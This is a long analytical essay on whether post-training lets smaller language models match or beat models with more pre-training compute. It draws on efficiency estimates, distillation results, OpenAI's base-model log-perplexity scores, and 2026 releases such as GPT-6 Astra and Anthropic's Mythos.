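Zhang and colleagues also found that scores rose more regularly with compute after post-training than before it. Base models trained with more compute often scored lower than those trained with less, but the best post-trained scores nearly always rose with compute. One likely reason is that a base model's score depends partly on incidental factors, such as how many exam-style questions were in its training text and whether it keeps to the requested format. Post-training teaches all the models what a test answer should look like, so the remaining differences depend more on what they learned in pre-training. The method also contributes, because each limit is based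 on the best of many post-trained versions, while each base model has only one score.

This regularity supports Heim and Koessler's like-for-like claim. In these data, pre-training compute predicts the score a model can reach after post-training better than it predicts the base model's score. If post-training made up for a lack of pre-training, compute should predict the post-training score less well. The improvement varied by task. Base models already scored close to the post-training limit on MMLU-Pro, which mostly tests knowledge, but far below it on MATH and IFEval.

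Small models have improved partly because developers pre-trained them on far more text. When Zhang and colleagues sorted models by parameters instead of compute in the same paper, they estimated that the limit for a 13-billion-parameter model had risen from 3% among the earliest models to 94% among the latest on MATH level 5, and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. Training a model of this size on 18 trillion tokens, the amount Alibaba used for Qwen2.5, takes nine times as much compute as training it on the 2 trillion that Meta used for Llama 2. On both tests, extra parameters also raised the odds of a right answer by more among the latest models than among the earliest.

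### How fast the compute needed for a score falls

Other researchers estimate how quickly the compute needed for a fixed score falls. MIRI's December 2025 analysis gives one of the highest estimates, up to about 60-fold a year. It uses an index from the company Artificial Analysis that averages ten benchmarks. For each level of the index, it lists the models that reached that level with less training compute than any before them, then fits a line to their compute over time to find the yearly fall. The 60-fold figure is a weighted average across levels, and the median is 16-fold.

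The individual slopes behind the average run from about 9-fold to 30,000-fold a year. The highest starts with xAI's Grok 3, which used an enormous amount of compute. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with much less. This slope is so steep because xAI had been less efficient, not because Anthropic discovered a far better way to train models in that week. A critic suggested that Grok 3 and another very large model, Llama 3.1 405B, accounted for the whole result. But removing both only lowered the average to 44-fold and left the median at 16-fold, and the critic withdrew the objection in that form.

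The expense of longer reasoning is harder to dismiss. Alibaba used about 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train Qwen2.5-72B. Seven and a half months later, its Qwen3-30B-A3B did better with about 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP, or about one-eleventh as much. But the newer model wrote about 60 million tokens to complete the index's tests, compared with 8.5 million for the older one, and was more expensive to run, which offset some of the saving in training compute. Developers may also have tuned later models more closely to the benchmarks. MIRI's own best guess, 20-fold a year, is well below its highest figure.

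These steep falls are compatible with the steady limits that Zhang and colleagues found. MIRI included reasoning models at their highest effort and tracked the most efficient model at each level, whereas Zhang and colleagues discounted such outliers and mostly used tests with no room for reasoning.

Several other estimates are much lower:

- Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* found a threefold fall per year between 2012 and 2023. It covers only pre-training.
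- *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts models that took different tests on one scale. Its main method gives sixfold a year, and its other methods give 10-fold and 20-fold.
- Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, used a public contest to train a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a fixed prediction error as fast as possible. Because the contest fixes the training data and the size of the model, it isolates changes in method. These brought about 1.6-fold a year since GPT-2, or 2.2-fold with a rough allowance for better data.

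In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho compares most of the published estimates and guesses 10-fold a year for all of training, with an 80% range of 2-fold to 50-fold. At each rate, developers would take this long to reach an old score with 100 times less compute:

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute | Years to save one generation |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach, methods only | 1.6 times | 10 |
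| Gundlach, with better data | 2.2 times | 6 |
| Epoch AI, pre-training only | 3 times | 4 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main method | 6 times | 2.6 |
| Epoch AI, overall guess | 10 times | 2 |
| MIRI, median | 16 times | 1.7 |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60 times | 1.1 |

By any of the faster estimates, a model can match one from a previous generation within two or three years. This doesn't refute Heim and Koessler, because the comparison is with an old model and the gain includes every improvement in pre-training. None of the estimates shows how much of the gain came from post-training.

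### Why the estimates differ

Estimates disagree partly because they define equal ability differently. The lowest are based on how well a model predicts ordinary text, and the highest on benchmarks. Developers now choose training data to suit the skills that benchmarks test, and Beren (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that most of the measured gain comes from such data. Llama 2 may still know more than Qwen3 about obscure forum posts from 2008, but nobody measures that. By this argument, a small new model can beat a large old one on every published test and still have learned less from the web as a whole.

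Gundlach is less convinced that better data explains so much. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on the same text many times, and would have gained a lot just by using a larger dataset once. Gundlach guesses that better text alone brought only a 2- to 4-fold gain over the period, though it may matter more on specialised tests such as FrontierMath.

One recent example shows how many things a single comparison can mix together. nanochat, a small model that Andrej Karpathy built, matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training it costs about $73, compared with $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019, a saving of about 600 times. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* guesses at how this might break down:

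600 ≈ 6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (better training methods) × 2.5 (better use of the chips) × 8 (better data)

Excluding cheaper hardware, that is a 100-fold gain in seven years, or slightly less than a doubling each year. This gain saved the equivalent of a whole generation of compute without reasoning training, so if a new model outperforms an old one, that doesn't by itself show that post-training was responsible.

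The choice of starting point also matters. MIRI measures how fast later developers catch up with a level somebody has already reached. These developers know the level is achievable, can copy published methods, and can train on the first model's answers. How fast new methods raise the highest level anyone has reached is a separate question, and it is harder to answer because nobody retrains an old design at today's scale just to compare.

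### Improvements that grow with scale

Some methods also become more valuable as models grow, which can make a yearly estimate of improvement in methods too high. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with made-up numbers. Suppose a mixture-of-experts design, in which a network uses only some of its parameters for each token, cuts the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP and by a factor of 4 in a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. Someone invents it while runs are small, and companies then scale up. An analyst who looks only at the large models will record a fourfold improvement in methods, even though most of it came from using the same method with more compute.

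*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports evidence that much of the historical gain was of this kind. Its experiments and published estimates suggest that by 2023, at the scale of large models, language-model training was about 3,360 times as efficient as with the older LSTM design. Moving from LSTMs to early Transformers accounts for a factor of 352, correcting the balance between model size and training text for another 3.7, and everything else for only about 2.6. In small runs, all the improvements since 2012 together give less than a 100-fold gain.

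The large-scale figures depend on extrapolating trends from experiments that used at most about 10¹⁸ FLOP to 10²³ FLOP. But if the pattern holds, a measured rate of progress depends on the reference model as well as on the methods. The Transformer seems to improve every year relative to an LSTM as companies train larger Transformers, but it doesn't improve relative to an earlier Transformer of the same design.

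This inflates the estimates more when they cover a longer period. In another of Davidson's examples, a company compares its 2025 and 2026 methods. The new methods' compute savings are about threefold at the scale of its larger 2026 model and 2.5-fold at the scale of its 2025 model. The bias is small over a single year but could be large over the decade that Epoch AI's pre-training estimate covers.

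Methods like these make leapfrogging harder. A developer with a small budget can copy a mixture-of-experts design but would get only the 1.1-fold saving, while a company with a large budget gets the fourfold one. Epoch AI suggests that post-training may also help larger models more, since training on human feedback or on reasoning would probably have done little for a model as small as GPT-2.

### Reasoning models on the Epoch Capabilities Index

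The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks into one number, on a scale that puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI used scores from 1 September 2026 to compare how fast the record score rose among reasoning models and among other models. The record for reasoning models rose by about 14 points a year, from o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The record for other models rose by about 6 points a year, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025.

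The fitted lines also show a jump in September 2024, when the line for reasoning models started nearly 5 points above the other line. That gap equals about nine months of progress at the older rate.

This mostly compares two eras. Epoch AI treats every model released after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model, so no trend line shows what non-reasoning models would have achieved by 2026. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), an earlier Epoch AI report that found the same break, notes that within a few months companies trained models to reason, greatly increased reinforcement learning, and let models use more compute on each answer. They also kept changing their base models and data.

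Index scores can be converted into compute only very roughly. Meta trained all sizes of Llama 2 on the same amount of text, and the 70-billion-parameter model scores 15 points higher than the 7-billion one, so a tenfold increase in compute added 15 points. In the Llama 3.1 family, a 50-fold increase added 14 points, or about 8 for each factor of ten. By June 2026, the trend for reasoning models was about 18 points above the older trend extended to that date. Gaining 18 points would take about 16 times as much compute at Llama 2's rate and about 190 times as much at Llama 3.1's, or between 0.6 and 1.1 generations. Between the two largest Llama 3.1 models, however, the gain was under 5 points for each factor of ten, and at that rate 18 points would take thousands of times as much compute. The index clearly shows that progress sped up, but not how many generations the extra progress is worth.

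The speed-up may also be narrower than one general index suggests. Epoch AI's April report examined four measures. Progress sped up on the index, METR's time horizons and a combined maths score, with trends two to three times as fast for reasoning models. These three measures lean heavily on programming and mathematics, which suit reinforcement learning. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code for unusual machine-learning problems, without outside tools, and companies haven't focused their training on that kind of task. But WeirdML had only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, which may be too little data to reveal a change.

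Even within mathematics and programming, a single score can hide differences in ability. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra led the overall index with 166 points, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 164. Astra scored a record 170 on the mathematics version, but it scored 164 on the software engineering version, behind Fable 5.1 with 167.

### Small models taught by large ones

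Distillation produces the most dramatic wins by small models over large ones. When DeepSeek released R1, it also trained several smaller models on R1's answers. Epoch AI compares R1 with the four built on Qwen2.5 models:

| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
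| Distilled 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

In DeepSeek's own tests, GPT-4o scored 74.6% on the same MATH problems, well below the smallest of these distilled models. Pre-training the small model took about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP, if Alibaba used the full 18 trillion tokens. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-4o is 4 × 10²⁵, about 250 times as much. On this test, then, the small model overcame a gap of more than one generation, counting a generation as a 100-fold increase in compute. On GPQA Diamond, however, it scored only 33.8%, compared with 49.9% for GPT-4o. Further pre-training also contributed to the maths result, since DeepSeek started its two smallest models from versions of Qwen2.5 that Alibaba had trained on extra mathematical text.

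The comparison with GPT-4o is one-sided because GPT-4o was an older model without reasoning training. Among models that learned from the same teacher, the larger ones did better on every test. The differences look small on MATH because all the scores are close to 100%, but on the harder AIME problems the 32B model scored more than twice as high as the 1.5B model.

The compute figure for a distilled model also excludes the compute used to train its teacher. Training R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 25 times as much as the smallest student. Copying R1's reasoning took little compute by comparison. Epoch AI estimates that it required about 4 billion tokens of text, which existed only because DeepSeek had already trained R1.

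This dependence limits what distillation can achieve. If the largest training run so far used 10²⁵ FLOP, distillation could let a much smaller run reach similar performance on some tasks. But as Epoch AI points out, it would not let another run of 10²⁵ FLOP exceed that performance. A developer could improve the student further with reinforcement learning, but could also give a larger model the same training.

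The savings are also smaller across a broad range of tasks. Epoch AI estimates that R1's students needed orders of magnitude less pre-training compute to reach a given score on MATH, but only several times less on GPQA Diamond. For general ability, it guesses, with low confidence, that the saving is several-fold. One piece of evidence is GPT-5 mini, which probably has several times fewer parameters than GPT-5. People comparing the two models' answers preferred GPT-5 only about 56% of the time, but OpenAI's mini models often do worse on tasks that need a lot of factual knowledge. Anson Ho, who wrote the analysis, would be surprised if a model 100 times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad set of abilities.

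Ho also considers whether a company with a tenth of a leading company's compute could catch up. New training methods don't close the gap if both companies use them, but distillation helps the company that is behind more than the leader. Ho thinks distillation could make the gap several times smaller, though probably not close it.

The record of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, is consistent with this. From January 2026, the best of them trailed the leading closed models on the Epoch Capabilities Index by an average of four months, or about 8 points, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic has accused three Chinese developers of open models, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of training on Claude's answers. If they did, it may have helped them stay close, but they have not overtaken the leading closed models. The leading companies could also widen the gap by keeping their strongest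 models to themselves, because other developers can't train on a model's answers without access to them.

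## What the leading companies' model lines show

Successive models from one company make a better comparison than models from different companies, because largely the same teams build them with related methods. They still aren't controlled experiments, because a company usually changes the base model, the post-training and the price at the same time, and rarely says how much compute it used. But OpenAI has at times improved its base models and at other times mostly its post-training, and in November 2026 it published a measure of its base models that helps to tell these periods apart.

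### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

According to Lockwood's notes in *GPT 4.5*, OpenAI staff said in a talk about GPT-4.5 that each whole GPT number stands for a 100-fold increase in compute. Half a number is therefore a tenfold increase, and GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, had roughly ten times the pre-training compute of GPT-4. The model offered a rare chance to see what half a generation of extra pre-training adds without reasoning training.

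GPT-4.5 disappointed many users. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that he believes OpenAI thought it was worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic. Neither was a reasoning model, so Anthropic's data and ordinary post-training seem to have improved coding more than OpenAI's extra pre-training did. Reasoning models built on smaller base models then beat GPT-4.5 on many other tasks, and in August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which was better at coding and search and probably took less compute to train.

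Epoch AI explains the change by comparing what another dollar of training would have bought. Until late 2024, most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. When reasoning training arrived, tripling the small part helped at least as much as tripling the large one. Epoch AI illustrates the saving with round numbers:

| | Pre-training | Post-training | Total |
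|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with the older methods | $200 million | $2 million | $202 million |
| The same performance with reasoning training | $20 million | $2 million | $22 million |

The second recipe is about nine times cheaper. But the tenfold cut in pre-training is Ho and Berg's estimate from early reasoning models. The table applies that estimate to GPT-4.5, so it is not separate evidence for it. The dollar figures are only illustrative and cover only the final training run. OpenAI's projected spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, and Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included.

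GPT-5 is therefore a good example of a one-sided win. If its base model had at least as much pre-training compute as GPT-4's, which OpenAI has not confirmed, the win spans at most about half a generation. It provides no evidence about the like-for-like comparison, because OpenAI never released a version of GPT-4.5 with GPT-5's post-training.

### Why OpenAI kept the smaller base

If larger base models had stopped being worth their cost, OpenAI would have had good reason not to give GPT-4.5 reasoning training. The other explanations all concern what OpenAI could manage in 2025. Epoch AI emphasizes the time and experiments this training would have required. Reinforcement learning takes a lot of trial and error, and each trial is slower on a larger model because the model has to generate its attempts. OpenAI was also in a hurry, because Anthropic's models had been beating its own at coding and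 some people had expected GPT-5 as early as November 2023. GPT-4.5 was probably itself an attempt at GPT-5.

OpenAI was also short of chips, many of which it needed to serve customers and run experiments. You estimated that it had around 500,000 at the start of 2025, and that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would occupy at least 200,000 of them, probably more. GPT-4 reportedly took about 25,000 chips of an older type for 90 to 100 days. The newer chips are about three times as good, so a run 100 times as large as GPT-4's would need about 800,000 of them for the same length of time.

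Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that a model is cheapest to serve when it fits in the memory of one tightly connected group of chips. OpenAI's older Nvidia systems had 0.6 to 1.4 terabytes per group, too little for a model with two trillion parameters stored at one byte each, which needs two terabytes for its parameters alone. Newer Nvidia systems had 14 to 20 terabytes per group, and Google and Amazon had built chips with 6 to 8. Nesov therefore expected OpenAI to keep the smaller GPT-5 as its flagship until it had enough of the new Nvidia systems, in mid to late 2026.

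By this account, customers got small base models because large ones, even if more capable, were expensive to serve at the time. Epoch AI gives less weight to the cost of serving, since OpenAI could have trained a large model and distilled it into a smaller one. If OpenAI did something like that with GPT-4.5, GPT-5 benefited from some of the larger model's pre-training, and the compute used for GPT-5's own run understates the total behind it. Epoch AI raises the general question of whether a small model's total compute should include that of a larger model that generated its training data, but doesn't say that OpenAI used GPT-4.5 this way for GPT-5.

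Other companies also kept training compute low for their leading models. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models, including o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used less than three times as much training compute as GPT-4. Over the same period, the compute used in the largest training runs was growing about fivefold a year, which would have allowed a model with more than 50 times GPT-4's compute.

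Grok 4 is hard to reconcile with the view that larger base models always win when both models have reasoning training. According to Transformer, xAI pre-trained it on more data than any earlier model and also used a lot of reinforcement learning, yet testers didn't find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. One possible reason is that xAI's methods were worse. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology said that xAI had "kind of tried to brute force their way to a result". Because the models come from different companies, the comparison can't separate the effect of base model size from that of better methods. It does show that better methods can make up for a lead in pre-training compute, at least when the lead is well under a generation.

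In September 2025, Epoch AI forecast that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than either GPT-5 or GPT-4.5. It reasoned that post-training had grown so quickly that tripling it would soon cost nearly as much as tripling the whole training budget. OpenAI would then have less reason to favour post-training, and would also have more chips. Epoch AI acknowledged that shortages of good text or training tasks might hinder this growth in compute. A few weeks later, Ord also predicted that the cheap gains from post-training would end.

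OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in the autumn of 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the model to years of research and large investments in pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment. This fits the forecast but doesn't confirm it, because a large investment in pre-training could mean better methods as well as more compute.

### OpenAI's scores for its base models

*Perplexity and Intelligence*, written in November 2026 by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, provides stronger evidence about the company's base models. It reports how well 13 of them, from GPT-3.5 onwards, predict a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's code that the company keeps out of training. Pachocki wants developers to use such scores to agree on limits to development. The scores are useful for the question of leapfrogging because they leave out most of what happens after pre-training. Long chains of thought, for example,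 greatly improve what a model can do without changing its score.

The measure is log-perplexity. For each token of the code, one takes the probability that the model gave to the correct next token, takes the negative natural logarithm of it, and averages the results:

log-perplexity = −(1/*n*) × [ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ]

A score of 0 would mean that the model predicted every token with certainty. The formula e^(−score) converts the average into a typical probability for the correct token, which is easier to picture.

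| Base model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | lower than GPT-4 | |
| GPT-5.2 | close to GPT-4 | about 40% |
| GPT-5.5 | close to GPT-4.5 | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about 0.82 | 44% |
| Model that began producing major mathematical results | about 0.76 | 47% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | far lower than GPT-5.2 | |
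| Unreleased internal model | lower than GPT-6.2 Astra | |
| Level at which Pachocki expects further new abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% |

The comparisons in words come from the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who went through the points on OpenAI's chart. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol is indirect. With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft tested its own MAI-2 Base on the same code, got 0.819, and described that as in the same range as Sol's base model.

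*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to the scores against release dates. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Over the whole earlier period, the fitted line falls by only 0.07 to 0.09, roughly the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 alone. At the later rate, the score falls by about 0.12 in nine months. The fit excludes the unreleased model, so the change of pace doesn't depend on it.

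OpenAI attributes most of the faster progress to long-term research and investment in compute, and a smaller part to AI systems automating some of the work. It says AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of the newest models.

### Three years of progress on a nearly unchanged base

GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025, almost three years after GPT-4, with a base model that scored about the same as GPT-4's. Mowshowitz concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress over that period came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. The progress was considerable. GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year after its release, and Epoch AI notes that no model since has led for half as long.

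If the bases really were equal, GPT-4 and GPT-5 would form a large own-base comparison, covering everything OpenAI learned about post-training between the two models. We can guess the size of the gain from the index, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet was on the older trend of 6 points a year, GPT-4 was at a little over 122, about 27 points below GPT-5. At the rates of the Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families (about 15 and 8 points for each tenfold increase in pre-training compute), a 27-point gain would take roughly 70 to 2,000 times as much pre-training compute, or 0.9 to 1.7 generations.

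This estimate is crude, but it is much larger than the tenfold gain from early reasoning training, as expected, because it also includes better ordinary post-training and several rounds of reinforcement learning. The upper part of the range would contradict the one-sided version of Heim and Koessler's claim if a generation is a tenfold increase in compute, and would come close to contradicting it if a generation is a 100-fold increase. Nobody can check the estimate directly, because no company has released a plain model with 100 or 1,000 times GPT-4's compute. OpenAI's only plain model above GPT-4 is GPT-4.5, which is about half a generation ahead.

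GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 have base models that score about the same, but OpenAI released the two 14 months apart and gave only GPT-5.5 modern post-training. GPT-4.5 disappointed people at its release. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 immediately took first place on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. If the two bases are about equally good, GPT-4.5's poor reception had more to do with its missing post-training than with any failure of pre-training. In that case, comparing a plain GPT-4.5 with an enhanced smaller model made the larger base look less valuable than it was.

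This also reconciles two readings of the series that seem to conflict. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the scores as confirmation that pre-training never stopped improving, while Mowshowitz sees little improvement between 2023 and late 2025. OpenAI had already shown with GPT-4.5 that pre-training could still produce a better base, but for most of 2025 it built its main products on bases no better than GPT-4's by this measure.

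### Mathematical results at 0.76

OpenAI had been testing its models on open problems in mathematics for more than a year. Pachocki writes that the models began producing groundbreaking results once the company moved to one with a log-perplexity of about 0.76. He also links GPT-4's log-perplexity to its ability to use a chain of thought productively, and values below 0.8 to major new abilities in cybersecurity. In each case, he says, nobody knew beforehand which abilities would appear at which log-perplexity.

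If the account is right, it is evidence for the like-for-like version of the claim. The earlier models that OpenAI tested on open problems also had plenty of reinforcement learning but didn't produce such results, which came with a better base. On this view, a better base raises the level that post-training can reach, as it did in the chess experiments.

But OpenAI hasn't published a test that applies the same reinforcement learning, number of agents and token budget to an older base. Mowshowitz accepts that the results began at about that time, but points out that everything else was improving too, so the lower score may not have caused the jump. Gradual improvement can also easily produce a sudden change. If a proof needs 200 steps and the model gets each one right 97% of the time, it completes the proof in about 0.2% of attempts. At 99% per step, it succeeds in about 13%. Either better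 post-training or a better base could raise the reliability of each step.

Pachocki also acknowledges that progress in methods blurs the line between pre-training and post-training. Earlier reasoning models may have written or selected some of the text used to train later base models, and they helped design the newest ones. Gains from post-training would then also appear in the next base model's scores.

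### Doubts about the scores

The most technical objection, which Mowshowitz notes, is that the published scores may not correct for a change in tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used the cl100k tokenizer, and OpenAI switched to o200k with GPT-4o. The newer one has a larger vocabulary, so it can cover the same text with fewer, longer tokens, each usually harder to predict.

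The new tokenizer could be hiding some real progress in pre-training during the flat stretch, which would make the gain from post-training look larger than it is. If the new tokenizer uses 5% fewer tokens for OpenAI's code, a model exactly as good as GPT-4 would score 0.91 / 0.95, or about 0.96. If GPT-5.2 still scores about 0.91, its base is better than GPT-4's by the equivalent of about 0.05 on the old scale, more than half the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 both came after the switch, so this problem shouldn't affect the comparison between them if they use the same tokenizer.

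Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, suggests that companies may need to report bits per byte instead. This measure divides the total error by the length of the text, so it doesn't depend on the number of tokens. The direct comparison with MAI-2 Base works only because Microsoft used OpenAI's tokenizer and had access to its test code.

OpenAI also says that it held out only a small amount of code for the test. According to Mowshowitz, Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz thinks this is unlikely but possible. The bend in the curve matters more to this argument than any single score because it is the main reason to believe that base models improved quickly in 2026 after a long pause.

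The test covers only code, and only OpenAI's. A model trained on more code will predict code better, even if it learns less about everything else. OpenAI concedes a version of this problem for GPT-2 and GPT-3, which were trained on little code, so their scores on this test would be a poor guide to their general ability. In 2026 every leading company was competing to sell coding agents, so some of the steep fall may come from a change in the mix of training text. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, researchers at Google DeepMind made the more general point that a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate.

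Equal steps on the scale may not be equally important either. Some of the code is unpredictable even in principle, so no model can reach 0, and OpenAI doesn't know how low the score can go. If the floor were 0.5, going from 0.99 to 0.91 would remove 16% of the avoidable error, while going from 0.76 to 0.69 would remove 27%. With a floor of 0.3, the figures would be 12% and 15%. Pachocki expects smaller improvements in the score to bring larger gains in ability as models get closer to the floor.

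OpenAI's chart plots scores against dates, which is its biggest gap for a comparison with training compute. Raschka would like the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis, because two base models with equal scores may have taken different amounts of compute. Pre-training methods improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. If compute efficiency tripled each year, as Epoch AI estimated for earlier years, GPT-5.2 could have matched GPT-4's score with about a twentieth of the compute. At Gundlach's estimate of 1.6-fold a year, it would have needed a little over a quarter.

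The flat scores have two possible explanations, and the chart alone can't show which is right. OpenAI may have kept compute roughly level and gained little from new pre-training methods, or it may have gained a lot and used those gains to make its models smaller and cheaper. In the second case, a base model with far less pre-training compute than GPT-4 supports a far more capable product, but better pre-training methods made up part of the difference in compute.

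### Which releases share a base

Outsiders don't know which models were built on the same base, which makes the effect of post-training harder to isolate. *Everything You Need to Know About GPT-5.5*, which Kirkovska wrote for the software company Vellum, describes GPT-5.5 as the first fully retrained base since GPT-4.5 and every release in between as an update to the same foundation. Others have said the same. But OpenAI's scores had already started to improve with GPT-5.3.

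GPT-5.3 may be both a separate base by OpenAI's measure and an update by Kirkovska's. A company can lower the error without starting from scratch by training an existing base further on new text, as Cursor did with Kimi K2.5 and Microsoft did with MAI-Base-1. Further training on code would be especially effective on a test made of code.

Some observers have wondered whether GPT-5.5 is GPT-4.5's base with much more reinforcement learning, which would fit their similar scores. If so, the two would be one of the cleanest own-base pairs available. But GPT-5.5's knowledge of events seems to run to the very end of 2024, probably too late for a model that OpenAI released in February 2025, so a new base from 2025 with about the same score is at least as likely. In that case, the two models would still match in measured quality but perhaps not in compute, since a later base could reach the same score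 with less compute.

### Mythos and larger models in 2026

In the spring of 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with striking abilities in finding and exploiting software flaws. It came two months after the company's previous flagship, Claude Opus 4.6. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, notes that Mythos costs about five times as much as Opus 4.6 and takes this as a sign that it is about five times larger. Anthropic did not provide this size estimate.

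Even if the inference is right, the increase in compute is uncertain. Training a model with five times the parameters on the same text takes five times the compute, about a third of a generation. If Anthropic also used five times as much text, the increase is 25-fold, or 0.7 of a generation. Either way, Mythos would be a substantial step up, but a smaller one than the step between earlier GPT generations.

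Prices are a poor measure of a model's size. A company may charge more because demand is high, because chips are scarce or because no competitor has a model as good. Todd reports that the price of renting computing power rose by about 30% in the four months before his essay, after years of falling by about 30% a year. Models also differ in the share of their parameters they use for each token, so cost per token doesn't track total size closely.

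Anthropic published a result on its own version of the capabilities index, on which Mythos represents about six months of progress in two months. When outsiders converted Anthropic's figures to Epoch AI's scale, Mythos was roughly on the existing trend. Todd thinks Anthropic's index may contain more coding and agent tasks, though a commenter replied that both charts use the same Anthropic data, with one merely rescaled. From the correlation between Anthropic's index and METR's results, Todd also projected that Mythos would have a time horizon of around 40 hours, compared with 14 for Opus 4.6, but METR's longest task took only 30 hours.

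Todd considers four explanations for the jump:

- Anthropic's models had been behind on the index, and Mythos was a lucky result or a catch-up.
- Anthropic increased training compute by an unusually large amount, which it can't keep doing at that rate.
- Models had begun to learn general skills, such as planning and correcting their own mistakes, that carry over to much longer tasks.
- AI had made Anthropic's researchers so productive that they could improve models three times as fast.

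He finds the first two most plausible and gives reasons to doubt the last. Anthropic's staff estimated that Mythos made them about four times as productive, but Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimates that the true figure for labour is about 1.6 times. Research also needs compute, so Todd calculates that this would make overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast. Besides, the staff mostly used earlier, weaker models while building Mythos.

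If the second explanation is right, Mythos and Opus 4.6 are close to the like-for-like comparison that GPT-4.5 never provided. Anthropic released them two months apart and gave both reasoning training, and Mythos, which apparently has the larger base, was clearly better at long tasks. Mythos Preview also got much further than the older and cheaper Sonnet 4.5 in McFadyen and colleagues' simulated cyberattack. Anthropic almost certainly improved its post-training between these releases as well, so the larger base probably doesn't explain all of the improvement. But nothing in these results suggests that post-training had made a larger base unnecessary.

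OpenAI's 2026 releases fit the same pattern. The table shows scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index for neighbouring flagship models. Artificial Analysis has revised the index, so scores are comparable only within a row.

| Earlier model | Later model | Change in price per token | Score of earlier model | Score of later model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | 2 times | 57 | 60 |
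| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | 2.5 times | 47 | 53 |

The first row comes from The Decoder and the second from Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs. GPT-5.6 Sol*. The scores are for high or maximum reasoning effort. In both rows, the later model had other changes besides a better base model, so neither row isolates the effect of pre-training.

The modest gains in best score understate the improvement, because a better model can also reach the same score with less thinking. GPT-5.5 used about 40% fewer tokens than GPT-5.4 to complete the index, so the total cost rose by only about 20% even though each token cost twice as much. Astra scored 50 at medium effort, higher than Sol at maximum effort.

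How well Astra did depended on the test. According to OODA Loop's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks*, Astra scored about the same as Sol on the general index at launch, and its higher price outweighed its savings in tokens. On an index of coding agents, it made large gains and matched Anthropic's Fable 5 at lower cost. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath. A stronger base model may therefore help little with everyday questions but a great deal with long or difficult work, where smaller models with the same kind of training were more likely to fall short.

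### Smaller models that catch up later

Smaller models have kept catching up with older, larger ones. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in three versions, with Sol as the flagship, Terra as a cheaper model for everyday work and Luna as the cheapest. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* says Terra is competitive with GPT-5.5, the company's best model only a few months earlier, at half the price.

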